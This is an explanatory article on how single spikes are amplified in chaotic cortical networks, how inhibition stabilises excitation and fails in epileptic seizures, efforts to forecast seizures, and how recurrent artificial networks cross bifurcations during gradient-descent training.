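Cortical neurons respond differently each time an animal receives the same stimulus. Some of this variation may carry information from other brain areas, and some is noise. London and colleagues wanted to find a lower limit on the noise. If a single random spike can change the activity of the whole network, the noise must be high even if everything else stays the same.

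The number of extra spikes that one spike causes in a neuron's direct targets equals the number of targets multiplied by the probability that a single input makes a target fire a spike it would not otherwise have fired. Anatomists put the number of targets at between 1,000 and 2,000. London and colleagues measured the probability in anaesthetised rats, in the area of cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They inserted a fine electrode into an excitatory neuron, injected brief pulses of current shaped like the current from a synapse, and counted spikes over the next 5 milliseconds.

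One pulse reveals nothing, because the neurons also fire spontaneously, so the effect appears only in averages over many pulses. In one neuron, a pulse of 25 picoamperes raised the probability of a spike by 0.004. Across 40 neurons, the probability rose by 0.061 for each picocoulomb of charge. The pulses created new spikes and did not merely bring forward spikes that were about to happen, since the total count stayed higher afterwards. According to earlier measurements, a typical excitatory input delivers about 0.31 picocoulombs, which gives

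0.061 × 0.31 ≈ 0.019 extra spikes per connection

1,500 × 0.019 ≈ 28 extra spikes per spike

with an uncertainty of 13 either way.

The figure of 28 is a calculation, which the group checked with a second experiment. They triggered spikes in ten neurons, using a total of 13,000 current pulses, and recorded spikes from nearby neurons with a 16-site probe. The calculation implied that each triggered spike should briefly raise the firing rate of neighbouring neurons by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second. The measured rise in the first 10 to 20 milliseconds was 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second. This supports the first round of amplification, but the later rounds are inferred from theory.

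If each of the 28 spikes caused 28 more, five rounds would produce 17 million. Growth slows well before that because the extra spikes also excite inhibitory neurons, which prevent other spikes. When an extra excitatory spike and an extra inhibitory spike reach the same neuron, their effects partly cancel.

A short calculation shows where the growth stops. Compare two runs of the network, and let m be the number of a neuron's K inputs that differ between them within the short time over which the neuron adds up its inputs. The chance that any one input differs is then m/K. The m differences have random signs, so together they have about √m times the effect of one. The neuron's own chance of firing differently is therefore √m·p, where p is the 0.019 from above. The neuron is typical of its own inputs, so the two chances must be equal:

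m/K = √m·p, and so √m = K·p ≈ 28

The voltage difference between the runs is proportional to √m, and so to the number of extra spikes that one spike causes. A fuller analysis, which allows for correlations and for a ceiling on the number of changed spikes, puts this noise at 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts. A single excitatory input changes the voltage by only about 1 millivolt.

This noise makes it hard for a neuron to time its spikes precisely. To time a spike reliably to within 1 millisecond, the neuron's voltage has to rise within that millisecond by about twice the size of the noise. In recordings from nine neurons, rises this fast occurred about once every three hours per neuron. Rises that would allow a precision of 5 milliseconds occurred less than once every 100 seconds. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code, in which the average firing rate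 of many neurons carries the information.

London and colleagues argue that a spike need not carry information, even though one extra spike can change all the activity that follows. Activity in the cortex is bounded, so if differences grow in some directions they must shrink in others, and this shrinking erases information about past activity. The pattern that follows an extra spike depends on that spike, but nobody could work backwards from the pattern to identify the spike.

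They acknowledge limits to their conclusion. Fast voltage rises may be more common in awake animals. The analysis also assumes that inputs add up linearly, but experiments on brain slices show that well-timed inputs to a single branch of a neuron can trigger a precisely timed spike. A rapidly changing stimulus can still produce precisely timed spikes as its first wave of activity passes through the cortex, so the argument applies to slowly changing stimuli and to later stages of processing.

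### Running the same cortex twice

Researchers can start a simulation twice from exactly the same state. *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008) simulated one million spiking neurons of 22 types, joined by almost half a billion synapses. The long-range connections followed a scan of a human brain, and the local wiring followed measurements from cats. At first, activity in the model died out within seconds. After 30 minutes of simulated time with random synaptic input, during which the synapses adapted, the network stayed active without noise or outside input. The researchers let it run for another 30 minutes and used the final state as their starting point.

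From there they ran the model twice, adding one spike to one neuron in the frontal cortex in the second run. The spike caused a cascade of extra and missed spikes that eventually changed the activity of every neuron. On average, the total electrical activity of the perturbed model took 400 milliseconds to differ from the original by one standard deviation. Removing a spike had the same effect, and the type and location of the neuron made no significant difference. A single extra synaptic input took longer to spread and often had no effect.

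The model was deterministic, so only the added spike could have caused the divergence. The result goes further than the rat experiment because the signal that diverged was a sum over the whole cortex, so even averaging over many neurons did not make spontaneous activity predictable. Activity in a real brain may diverge in less than 400 milliseconds, because the model had far fewer neurons and synapses, and divergence became faster as the network grew.

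Izhikevich and Edelman offered two interpretations of their result. Perhaps only statistical patterns matter because individual spikes are too volatile, or perhaps every spike helps determine the state of the brain. Both can be true, because a spike can have large effects that nobody can trace back to it.

### Large currents that nearly cancel

This sensitivity comes partly from the balance between excitation and inhibition. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 1, and it receives 1,000 excitatory connections, each of strength 1/√1000, or about 0.032. If about 100 of them deliver a spike within the neuron's integration time, the total excitation is about 3.2, more than three times the threshold. Inhibition of about the same size cancels most of it. But the number of spikes arriving varies randomly, typically by about 10 in 100, so excitation and inhibition each fluctuate by about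 0.32. The difference between them fluctuates by about 0.45, and these fluctuations determine when the neuron fires.

Adding connections does not average the fluctuations away. With 10,000 connections of strength 0.01, each current is about 10, but the difference between them still fluctuates by about 0.45.

In *Chaos in neuronal networks with balanced excitatory and inhibitory activity*, van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky (1996) showed that the two currents balance without tuning in large, sparsely connected networks with fairly strong synapses. When excitation rises, inhibitory neurons also fire more and bring activity back down. If this inhibition fails, activity can grow uncontrollably, as it does in some seizures. The balanced state is strongly chaotic even when the outside input is constant. In a longer paper, *Chaotic Balanced State in a Model of Cortical Circuits* (1998), they showed that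 the network's state is extremely sensitive to small differences at the start.

The same cancellation makes the average firing rate easy to predict. Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, studied a network in which each neuron receives a constant excitatory current √K·I₀ and inhibitory spikes of strength J₀/√K from K other neurons. If the neurons fire at an average rate ν and integrate their input over a time τ, the mean input to each is

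√K·(I₀ − J₀·τ·ν)

Since √K is large, the network can stay balanced only if the bracket is close to zero, so ν ≈ I₀/(J₀·τ). With I₀ = 0.1, J₀ = 1 and τ = 10 milliseconds, this gives 10 spikes per second. The formula does not include the wiring diagram or the starting state, and it agreed well with simulations of 10,000 neurons.

Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky found a similar regularity in how the network responds to a changing input. Although single neurons are highly nonlinear, the network's overall activity is proportional to the input and follows changes in it much faster than a single neuron could. At any moment some neurons are close to firing, so the network responds almost at once.

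### When tiny disturbances fade and a missing spike does not

Monteforte and Wolf also computed the Lyapunov exponents of their network. One exponent, which corresponds to a shift in time, is always zero, and the rest were negative. Very small disturbances died out in about 10 milliseconds, so by the usual criterion the network was not chaotic, even though its neurons fired irregularly.

They then suppressed a single spike. The neurons that would have received it were briefly less inhibited, and on average one of them fired an extra spike, which made up for the missing one. In a network where each neuron received 1,000 connections and fired ten times a second, the average firing rate recovered in about a tenth of a millisecond. But the difference between the network's detailed state and that of the undisturbed run grew tenfold about every quarter of a millisecond, until the two spike patterns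 had nothing in common.

This combination is the "stable chaos" that Clark mentions, and the order of the spikes helps to explain it. When a neuron in this network receives a spike, its timing shift becomes a weighted average of its own earlier shift and the sender's. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the largest shift cannot grow. Jahnke, Memmesheimer and Timme (2009), in *How Chaotic is the Balanced State?*, proved a bound of this kind for spike sequences that differ slightly in timing but have the same order. A missing spike changes the sequence, so the bound no longer applies.

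Monteforte and Wolf divide the network's possible states into tangled "flux tubes". Trajectories inside a tube converge, but neighbouring tubes separate exponentially fast. A disturbance of size ε pushes the network out of its tube with probability 1 − exp(−ε/r), where r is the typical tube radius. This radius is proportional to 1/(√(K·N)·ν), so quadrupling the number of neurons, N, halves it. In an infinitely large network, any disturbance of fixed size would push the network out of its tube, even though the Lyapunov exponents are negative at every finite size.

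The network's tolerance also varies from moment to moment. *Statistical mechanics of phase-space partitioning in large-scale spiking neuron circuits* (2017) shows that a tube's wall moves steadily closer to the trajectory inside it and occasionally jumps away.

Unlike real neurons, the neurons in this model fire the instant their voltage crosses a threshold. In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) varied how sharply a spike begins. A sharper onset makes a neuron more unstable as its voltage shoots up, but it also shortens that phase, so fewer incoming spikes arrive during it. When onsets were gradual, many neurons contributed to the chaos almost continuously. Sharp onsets left the network nearly stable for long periods, interrupted by short bursts of strong instability involving only a few neurons. Based on their biophysics, real cortical neurons appear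 to be in this second regime, which Engelken and colleagues call sparse chaos.

In networks of inhibitory neurons, a sharp enough onset removed chaos, though larger networks needed a sharper onset. Networks with strong enough excitation stayed chaotic however sharp the onset was. Firing rates and the irregularity of the spikes hardly varied across these changes, so irregular firing in a recording is poor evidence about how chaotic the cortex is.

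### When a stimulus takes over

Variability in the cortex usually falls when a stimulus arrives, which would be surprising if amplified noise always dominated. *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex* (Hennequin, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2018) explains this drop without chaos, proposing that noise makes activity fluctuate around a single stable attractor that depends on the stimulus.

The strongest evidence of reliable spiking comes from the same part of the cortex that London and colleagues studied. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice that were moving their whiskers against an object. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch, and the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is mathematically possible. The minimum is above zero because a neuron cannot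 fire a fraction of a spike. If a neuron averages 1.3 spikes per touch, its count varies least when it fires one spike on 70% of touches and two on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.21. Random firing at the same average rate would have a variance of 1.3.

These mice were awake, the neurons were in layer 4, where touch signals first arrive, and each touch was sudden. London and colleagues had recorded from layer 5 under anaesthesia and had excluded sudden stimuli from their argument. The two results are compatible, but the mouse data show that noise does not always prevent cortical spikes from being precisely timed.

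*Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) describes a detailed simulation of rat cortex that shows both kinds of behaviour can occur in one circuit. The simulation included the randomness of real synapses, which sometimes fail to release their transmitter, and this made runs diverge rapidly. Yet weak input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, briefly overcame the chaos and produced reliable spike times. Strong input similarly suppresses chaos in random rate networks.

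### Tracing the influence of one neuron

Since 2010, experimenters have learned to activate a chosen neuron with light while a microscope records hundreds of others. Khoury, Ferrone and Runyan (2025), in *Local Differences in Network Organization in the Auditory and Parietal Cortex*, stimulated each target neuron at least 100 times in mice. Close neighbours tended to become more active and more distant neurons less active. In the auditory cortex, about 8% of the excitatory or unclassified neurons they tested became more active and 2% less active. The excited zone was wider and the suppressed zone narrower in the parietal cortex, which combines information from several senses.

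In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) found wider excitation and little suppression in the visual cortex of resting mice. They added between one and seven spikes to a single neuron within 132 milliseconds. About 15% of the other neurons they recorded fired more, and fewer than 1% fired less. The response grew slowly with the number of added spikes, and seven spikes produced only about 1.7 times as much activity as one.

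The same experiment also tests the claim that activity cannot encode which spike disturbed it. In seven of the recording sessions, Ribeiro and colleagues stimulated up to ten different neurons in turn. A classifier given only the other neurons' activity could identify the stimulated one far more often than chance. But this information disappeared quickly, and the stimulus was often several spikes rather than one. London and colleagues' claim may still hold for a single spike once the information about it has had time to fade, but activity in the first tenth of a second contains more information about the stimulus than their argument suggests.

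*Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025) reports activating more than 1,000 groups of neurons with similar visual preferences in 15 mice. Even the direction of the surrounding network's response depended on the size of the group.

None of these experiments shows that individual spikes are predictable. Khoury and colleagues needed at least 100 repetitions to map each neuron's influence, and Ribeiro and colleagues found that the variability of the surrounding neurons did not fall during stimulation. A spike can have a regular average effect even if its effect on any one occasion is uncertain. The 28 extra spikes in the rat are also an average.

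### Predicting a brain from its wiring

Wiring diagrams of the brain, called connectomes, provide another test of what is predictable. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) simulated the central brain of an adult fruit fly, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Every neuron followed the same simple threshold rule. When its sugar-sensing taste neurons were activated, the model correctly predicted neurons that respond to taste and are needed to start feeding. The model also predicted which neurons would activate the feeding muscles, and stimulating those neurons in real flies confirmed the prediction.

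In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 types of neurons involved in seeing motion. The connectome included the connections but not the properties of individual neurons and synapses, so the group set those properties by training the network to detect motion. The network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, none of which were used in the training.

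Both models predict which neurons respond to a stimulus and how, not the exact time of each spike over a long run. They also concern pathways that a stimulus drives strongly, where cortical activity is more reliable too. Their success therefore does not conflict with the divergence in Izhikevich and Edelman's model, which had no input. Without input, forecasts of that model's exact spike pattern and of its total activity from moment to moment fail within a fraction of a second. Average firing rates and typical responses to a stimulus remain predictable.

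Behaviour usually depends on enough neurons to be predictable in the same way, but it can depend on a small number. Izhikevich and Edelman cite an experiment in which stimulating one neuron in a rat's cortex affected the rat's responses in a detection task. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) trained mice to report when light activated neurons in the whisker area of their cortex, and found that the mice needed about 14 active neurons to notice.

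## Epileptic seizures: when inhibition no longer restrains excitation

In a healthy cortex, inhibition keeps average activity steady even though individual spikes are unpredictable. During an epileptic seizure, one of the most studied failures of a network with feedback, the average becomes abnormal too. Large groups of neurons fire strongly, often in rhythm, for seconds or minutes, and the person may convulse or lose consciousness. About 65 million people have epilepsy, and drugs fail to control seizures in roughly a third of them (Laiou, Kraljevic and colleagues, 2025, *Seizure forecasting by tracking cortical response to electrical stimulation*).

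Some of the earliest evidence about the cause of seizures came from poisons. The review *Interneuronal modulations as a functional switch for cortical computations* reports that bicuculline, picrotoxin and high doses of penicillin all block inhibitory synapses and trigger seizures.

### A loop that needs another loop to hold it

Excitatory neurons in the cortex connect heavily to one another, so their activity feeds itself. A model with one excitatory and one inhibitory population is enough to show the danger. Let E and I be the amounts by which the two populations' activity differs from its usual level:

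dE/dt = −E + w_EE·E − w_EI·I + a

dI/dt = −I + w_IE·E − w_II·I + b

The weight w_EI is the strength of inhibition onto the excitatory cells, and a and b are external drives. Both populations have the same time constant, which we use as the unit of time. We set w_EE = 2, w_IE = 2 and w_II = 0.5.

Suppose first that the inhibitory cells cannot react, so I stays at 0. The first equation becomes dE/dt = E, and any small excess grows about 2.7-fold per unit of time. Runaway growth occurs whenever w_EE is greater than 1, though the rate depends on w_EE. An inhibition-stabilised network is one that would run away like this if its inhibitory cells could not react, but is stable when they can.

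When both populations are free to respond, the Jacobian has rows (1, −w_EI) and (2, −1.5). Small disturbances die out if the sum of its diagonal entries is negative and its determinant is positive. The sum is −0.5 whatever the strength of inhibition, and the determinant is 2·w_EI − 1.5, which is positive only when w_EI is above 0.75.

| w_EI | Lasting rise in E for one unit of extra drive to E | What happens to small disturbances |
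|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | fade at rate 0.25 |
| 1 | 3 | fade at rate 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 15 | fade at rate 0.25 |
| 0.76 | 75 | fade at rate 0.04 |
| 0.7 | no limit | grow at rate 0.15 |

Halving the inhibition from 2 to 1 leaves the network stable, and disturbances fade as quickly as before. They begin to fade more slowly only when w_EI drops below about 0.78, just before the network fails. Testing only how fast the network recovers would therefore give almost no warning. The lasting response to a steady push gives an earlier warning, because it has already grown 25-fold when w_EI reaches 0.8.

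In the linear model, runaway activity grows without limit. Real neurons have a maximum firing rate, so their activity moves to another bounded pattern instead.

Inhibition must also be fast enough. If the inhibitory cells in this model take more than 1.5 times as long to respond as the excitatory ones, the network's activity oscillates with growing amplitude even at w_EI = 2, because inhibition arrives so late that it overshoots.

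### More drive, less activity

Extra drive to the inhibitory cells of an inhibition-stabilised network can, oddly, lower their activity. With w_EI = 2, one steady unit of extra drive (b = 1) first raises their activity, which suppresses the excitatory cells. The excitatory cells then excite one another less, and their activity, E, falls further, to 0.8 below its usual level. The inhibitory cells now receive 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 fewer units of excitation from the excitatory cells and only 1 more from outside. Their activity settles 0.4 below where it began, even though the extra drive is still on.

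Neuroscientists call this the paradoxical effect, and in this model it occurs only if the excitatory cells would be unstable without inhibition. With w_EE = 0.5, the same extra drive raises inhibitory activity by about 0.1. Experimenters can therefore test whether a piece of cortex depends on inhibition for its stability by looking for this effect.

Ozeki, Finn and colleagues (2009), in *Inhibitory Stabilization of the Cortical Network Underlies Visual Surround Suppression*, found this stabilization in the visual cortex of cats. A neuron there often fires less when a striped pattern extends beyond the small region of the visual field that drives it. They recorded from inside 34 such cells and found that the surrounding stripes reduced the excitation a cell received by 51% on average and the inhibition by 38%. This contradicted the usual explanation, that the surrounding stripes increase inhibition.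 In all six cells with recordings stable enough to show rapid changes, inhibition rose for 30 to 50 milliseconds before it fell, as the model predicts.

A more direct test is to stimulate the inhibitory cells themselves. In *Inhibition stabilization is a widespread property of cortical networks*, Sanzeni, Akitake and colleagues (2020) used light to stimulate all types of inhibitory neurons in awake mice. They identified the inhibitory cells by later blocking the synapses and checking which neurons the light still excited. Of the 56 inhibitory neurons identified in the visual cortex, about nine in ten fired less under weak light. Stronger light nearly silenced the excitatory cells, and inhibitory firing then rose again. The group also found this paradoxical effect in areas that handle touch and movement. It appeared without any sensory stimulus, so the dependence on inhibition is not limited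 to periods of strong activity.

Fitting a two-population model to the data from visual cortex gave a median excitatory-to-excitatory weight, w_EE, of 4.7 and a most likely value of 2.5, both well above 1. In the fitted model, inhibition could respond up to 5.3 times as slowly as excitation before oscillations grew. The estimated ratio was 4.4, close to that limit.

Earlier experiments had often failed to find the effect, perhaps because they stimulated too few cells. When Sanzeni and colleagues used a virus that made only some neurons of one inhibitory type sensitive to light, the average effect disappeared. Their model reproduced this result when they stimulated 60% of its inhibitory cells. *In vivo evidence for paradoxical suppression of inhibitory cells* (Carlson, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary signs of the effect in images of individual inhibitory neurons in ferrets.

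Seizures caused by blocking inhibition are weaker evidence because, as Sanzeni and colleagues point out, the cortex might depend on inhibition only in the particular states that lead to seizures. Ozeki and colleagues note that a network whose excitatory cells are stable at rest could also jump to high activity once it loses enough inhibition. Inhibition is also not the only possible limit on runaway activity. *Interleaving asynchronous and synchronous activity in balanced cortical networks* describes models in which excitatory synapses limit it themselves by weakening with use.

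### Seizure onset as a bifurcation

A linear model can show that the resting state becomes unstable, but not what replaces it. Viktor Jirsa and colleagues addressed this in *On the nature of seizure dynamics* (2014) with a model called the Epileptor. Five variables are enough to describe how a seizure starts, develops and stops, according to the commentary *On the modelling of seizure dynamics*.

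*Computational Modeling of Seizure Dynamics Using Coupled Neuronal Networks* describes the roles of the Epileptor's five variables. Two fast variables can either rest or oscillate rapidly, and both behaviours are stable over some range of conditions. Two slower ones produce the large spikes and waves that doctors see in recordings. The fifth changes over tens of seconds and moves the others into and out of the seizure. Because the Epileptor does not represent particular cells or chemicals, this slow variable could stand for many biological processes.

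The seizure begins at a saddle-node bifurcation, where a stable fixed point meets an unstable one and both disappear. The simplest example is

dx/dt = a + x²

At a = −1, the resting state x = −1 attracts nearby trajectories and x = 1 repels them. A disturbance must push the system more than 2 units from rest to pass the repelling point. At a = −0.01, the two points are at −0.1 and 0.1, so a push of just over 0.2 is enough. Small disturbances also fade more slowly, at a rate of 0.2 instead of 2. Above a = 0 there is no resting state, and x grows without bound even if nothing disturbs it.

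A seizure can therefore start either because the resting state disappears or because a disturbance pushes the brain out of it. Lepeu, van Maren and colleagues (2024), in *The critical dynamics of hippocampal seizures*, tested the second route in the hippocampus, the site of most human seizures. In 17 mice without epilepsy, flashes of light that activated excitatory neurons 20 times a second caused a seizure after a median of 5 seconds. Electrical pulses did the same in seven patients after a median of 3 seconds. Healthy mouse brains can thus enter a seizure state. Any healthy human brain can too, if given a strong enough electric shock, as Bernard, Jirsa and colleagues (2014) note in *On Seizure Dynamics and Propagation*.

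Changing the strength of inhibition changed the seizure threshold, the amount of stimulation needed to trigger a seizure. Mice needed 97% more stimulation after a drug that strengthens inhibition, and 17% less after a small dose of a drug that weakens it. In one patient tested before and after a drug that strengthens inhibition, the threshold rose from 2 seconds of stimulation to 4.

Seizures do not all follow the same pattern. *A taxonomy of seizure dynamotypes* classifies them by the bifurcations at which they start and stop, and finds that the same patient can have several types. According to *A unified physiological framework of transitions between seizures, sustained ictal activity*, some seizures appear to start without any bifurcation.

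### The disputed warning sign

If the resting state gradually weakens before it disappears, the brain should recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing. Doctors cannot easily measure recovery directly, so most studies look for two side effects in electrical recordings. The signal should fluctuate more (higher variance) and resemble its own recent past more closely (higher autocorrelation).

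Two studies published less than a year apart reached opposite conclusions about whether critical slowing down precedes epileptic seizures. In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) examined 105 seizures in 28 patients, using 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the skull. They compared the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording, then repeated this with shuffled seizure times. Only about a seventh of the 1,647 recording sites passed this test, and data from most of those suggested faster recovery. Two or three patients showed slowing, at 1–2% of their sites. The study's two measures both rose and fell with the daily cycle of sleep and waking.

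*Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility* (Maturana, Meisel and colleagues, 2020) analyzed much longer recordings, with 2,871 seizures in 14 patients. In 13 patients, the signal changed close to seizure onset in a way that suggested a critical transition. In nine, autocorrelation and variance also rose over the preceding tens of minutes to hours. Both measures followed daily cycles and, in some patients, cycles lasting many days. Seizures tended to occur while the measures were rising, although in four patients most occurred while they were falling.

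Maturana and colleagues argue that the earlier studies looked at too short a time scale, and that recordings are unstable in the first weeks after surgery. Their longer recordings are stronger evidence that these measures track seizure risk than that critical slowing is the cause. A daily rhythm would affect the brain's signals with or without epilepsy, as the group acknowledges, and anything that follows the same rhythm as seizures will help to predict them. Recordings of single neurons in patients also showed no sign that the cortex moves toward instability before a seizure, according to *Assessing criticality in pre-seizure single-neuron activity of human epileptic cortex*, though the electrodes may have missed the small area where the seizures began.

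The theory allows for seizures without warning. Wilkat and colleagues note that a random fluctuation, or a change in conditions too fast for the brain to follow, can push the brain into a seizure without its resting state first becoming less stable.

Stimulating the brain and measuring its response avoids some of the ambiguity. Lepeu and colleagues gave eight mice a seizure-inducing dose of the drug that weakens inhibition, then stimulated their brains with a single pulse of light every 8 to 12 seconds. In the last four minutes before a seizure, the response to each pulse was on average 54% larger than at the start. Six of the 18 seizures began with a pulse. This shows that critical slowing can precede a seizure in a living brain. However, the drug was steadily pushing the mice toward the threshold, and spontaneous seizures may not begin that way.

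### How well can seizures be forecast?

The long recordings came from the first human trial of an implanted warning device, made by the company NeuroVista. In 2010 and 2011, three centres in Melbourne enrolled 15 adults whose seizures had resisted drugs. Surgeons placed 16 electrodes on the surface of each patient's brain, and the device first collected data to train an algorithm for that patient. Eleven patients qualified for live warnings, which required the algorithm to put more than 65% of their seizures in high-risk periods and to do better than chance.

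According to Maturana and colleagues, the share of seizures in high-risk periods dropped from 72% during training to 58% once the warnings went live, and patients spent 25% of their time under a high-risk warning. After four months of warnings, patients had no significant change in anxiety, depression, seizure severity or quality of life. The recordings also showed that seizure diaries can be very unreliable. One patient who reported 11 seizures a month actually had 102, according to NeuroNews International's *Implanted device predicts epilepsy seizures in humans*.

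Maturana and colleagues later used the same recordings to test a forecast based on autocorrelation, variance and the rate of small abnormal spikes between seizures. The algorithm began forecasting after a patient's tenth seizure and learned only from past seizures. The periods it labeled high-risk made up 9% of the time and contained 77% of seizures. That is more than eight times as many as expected from their length alone, compared with about 2.3 times in the original trial. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined high risk differently, and nobody acted on the later forecasts. The group credits most of the improvement to the long cycles.

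Even a forecast with good figures can leave a patient waiting many hours under warning. One patient in the later test had a seizure about every five days and was forecast to be at high risk 8% of the time, which is nearly ten hours of warning for each seizure. Still, 15% of this patient's seizures came when the forecast risk was low.

More recently, Laiou and colleagues tried probing in eight hospital patients, sending pairs of electrical pulses into their brains every five minutes for 12 to 26 hours. They trained a forecast on seven patients and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each patient. Responses to the pulses predicted seven of the eight seizures, with warnings active 14% of the time. The score for improvement over chance was 0.74, compared with 0.54 for recordings made just before the pulses. When the forecast could not use data from later in the recording, the scores fell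 to 0.59 and 0.34 in the five patients with enough data. Of the time windows tested, the best was four to five seconds after the first pulse, while those covering the first tenth of a second gave no improvement over chance. Because the study tried several windows and analysed only one seizure per patient, the advantage of probing needs a larger test.

Probing also improved forecasts in epileptic rats, according to *Perturbation‐induced responses improved seizure forecasting in epileptic rats* (2026), which describes progress in humans since the first trial as modest. In *Rhythms in longitudinal thalamic recordings are linked to seizure risk*, Zhang, Netoff and colleagues (2026) found cycles in recordings from implants deep in the brain and linked them to seizure risk. They relied on patients' own reports of seizures and have not yet tested the link on future seizures. In another study, *A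 Digital Intervention for Capturing Real-Time Health Data for Epilepsy Seizure Forecasting*, researchers plan to collect data from smartwatches and a phone app until mid-2027.

Seizure forecasts can therefore identify hours or days of high risk for some patients, but they rarely predict the moment of onset.

### Learning as a slower loop

Learning can also push a brain toward instability. Hebbian plasticity strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. The stronger connections make those neurons more active together, which strengthens the connections again. In the two-population model, raising w_EE from 2 to just above 2.5 causes growing oscillations, even if w_EI stays at 2.

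Neurons can compensate when they fire too much, for example by weakening their excitatory synapses. In *Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector*, Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner (2013) studied how fast this compensation must be. They simulated 25,000 spiking neurons with a learning rule based on experiments. Each neuron kept a running average of its own firing rate, and its synapses weakened more readily when that average was above a target. They varied the length of time the average covered.

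The network stayed stable through 24 hours of simulated time only if the average covered seconds to minutes. Activity exploded when the averaging period was slightly longer than a critical value. With a very short period, the network could fall silent instead.

A linear version of their simplified model explains the limit. Let x be the excess firing rate and y the neuron's running estimate of it:

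dx/dt = k·(x − 2y)

τ·dy/dt = x − y

The excess grows at rate k without compensation, and compensation stabilizes the network only if τ is less than 1/k. For example, if learning alone would multiply the excess by 2.7 in one minute, the estimate must cover less than the past minute. Making the compensation stronger, by replacing the 2 with a larger number, does not change this limit because the problem is delay, as with slow inhibition.

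Most compensation measured in experiments takes hours or days, while synapses can change within a minute. Zenke and colleagues conclude that the brain either has a faster mechanism or quickly switches learning on and off. Their result depends on the learning rule, and some simpler rules largely avoid the problem but match experiments less well. Some networks with slower learning passed the test but failed after 22 hours, which the group thinks may have happened because structure had gradually formed in the connections.

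### From the cortex to artificial networks

The mathematics of the two-population model applies to any recurrent network in which strong positive feedback depends on negative feedback for stability. Such a network can pass every test after a large change in its weights and then fail after a small one. In a simulation with time steps of 0.1, lowering w_EI from 0.8 to 0.7 changes the next value of E by only 1% of I. That difference hardly matters in a single pass, but activity runs away when the loop repeats.

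Weakening all the feedback would remove the danger of runaway excitation, but strong feedback is also useful. *Inhibitory-stabilization is sufficient for history-dependent computation in a randomly connected attractor network* describes a model network that inhibition keeps stable. The network has many attractors, which are activity states it can settle into, and these let its response depend on past inputs.

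Seizures are hard to forecast largely because biological factors such as sleep, hormones and drugs may shift a brain's seizure threshold, and because doctors see only what a few electrodes record. With an artificial network, an engineer can read every weight and state, calculate the Jacobian at a fixed point, and run copies from the same state to see which disturbances set off runaway activity. Some designs guarantee stability from the start. In networks without that guarantee, runaway activity stops at the function's limits if the units are tanh, but with ReLU units it can grow until the computer's number format overflows.

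Most artificial networks also stop learning before people use them, so they lack the slower loop. If a network keeps learning, compensation need not lag, because the program can rescale the weights in the same update that strengthens them. Most models of Hebbian learning already do this, according to *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity*.

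## Small recurrent networks that change behaviour abruptly during training

Most artificial networks keep their weights fixed in use, but training changes them thousands of times. Even a small change can carry a recurrent network across a bifurcation, a point where its dynamics change qualitatively.

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and the gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Each update moves every weight downhill by its slope times a small number, the learning rate. This works well as long as the slopes at the current weights are a good guide to how a small step will change the loss.

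### One neuron and one weight

A single neuron that feeds itself shows how the guide can fail:

x(t+1) = tanh(w·x(t))

When w is between 0 and 1, every starting state leads to 0. At w = 1.1, positive starts end near 0.50 and negative starts end near −0.50. The state 0 is still a fixed point, but nearby states now move away from it. The change at w = 1 is a pitchfork bifurcation, in which one stable state splits into two with an unstable one between them.

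Suppose an update raises w from 0.99 to 1.01. A neuron that starts at 0.1 will then have a state of 0.13 after 50 steps instead of 0.055, and 0.17 after 1,000 steps instead of 0.000004.

Suppose we want the neuron to settle at 0.5 when starting from a positive value, and the loss is its squared distance from 0.5 after a very long run.

| w | End state | Loss | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
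| 0.9 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.0001 | 0.017 | 0.233 | −84 |
| 1.01 | 0.172 | 0.108 | −5.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.503 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

The slope of the loss is zero below w = 1, so gradient descent does not change w there. Just above 1, the slope is very steep. At w = 1.0001, a learning rate of 0.01 would raise w by 0.84 in one update. The neuron would then settle at 0.94, with a loss of 0.19, only slightly lower than before.

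The end state of this neuron moves continuously as w passes 1, but in 1992 Kenji Doya described a neuron whose end state jumps. Its rule is x(t+1) = 5σ(x(t)) + b, where σ is the sigmoid, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, and training adjusts only b. As b falls past about −2.66, the upper of two attractors disappears and the end state drops from 0.96 to −2.12. No value of b gives a stable end state between −0.96 and 0.96, so training b cannot make this neuron settle at 0.

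### Why gradients explode or vanish

To compute a gradient, the standard algorithm unrolls the recurrent network and applies the chain rule backwards through the copies. A weight θ affects the state at every step k, and each of those effects then travels forward to the final step T:

dL/dθ = Σ_k (∂L/∂x(T)) · J(T)·J(T−1)·…·J(k+1) · (direct effect of θ on x(k))

Here L is the loss at step T and J(t) is the Jacobian at step t. For the tanh neuron near 0, every Jacobian is w. Over 100 steps, the product of the Jacobians is about 13,800 at w = 1.1 and 0.00003 at w = 0.9.

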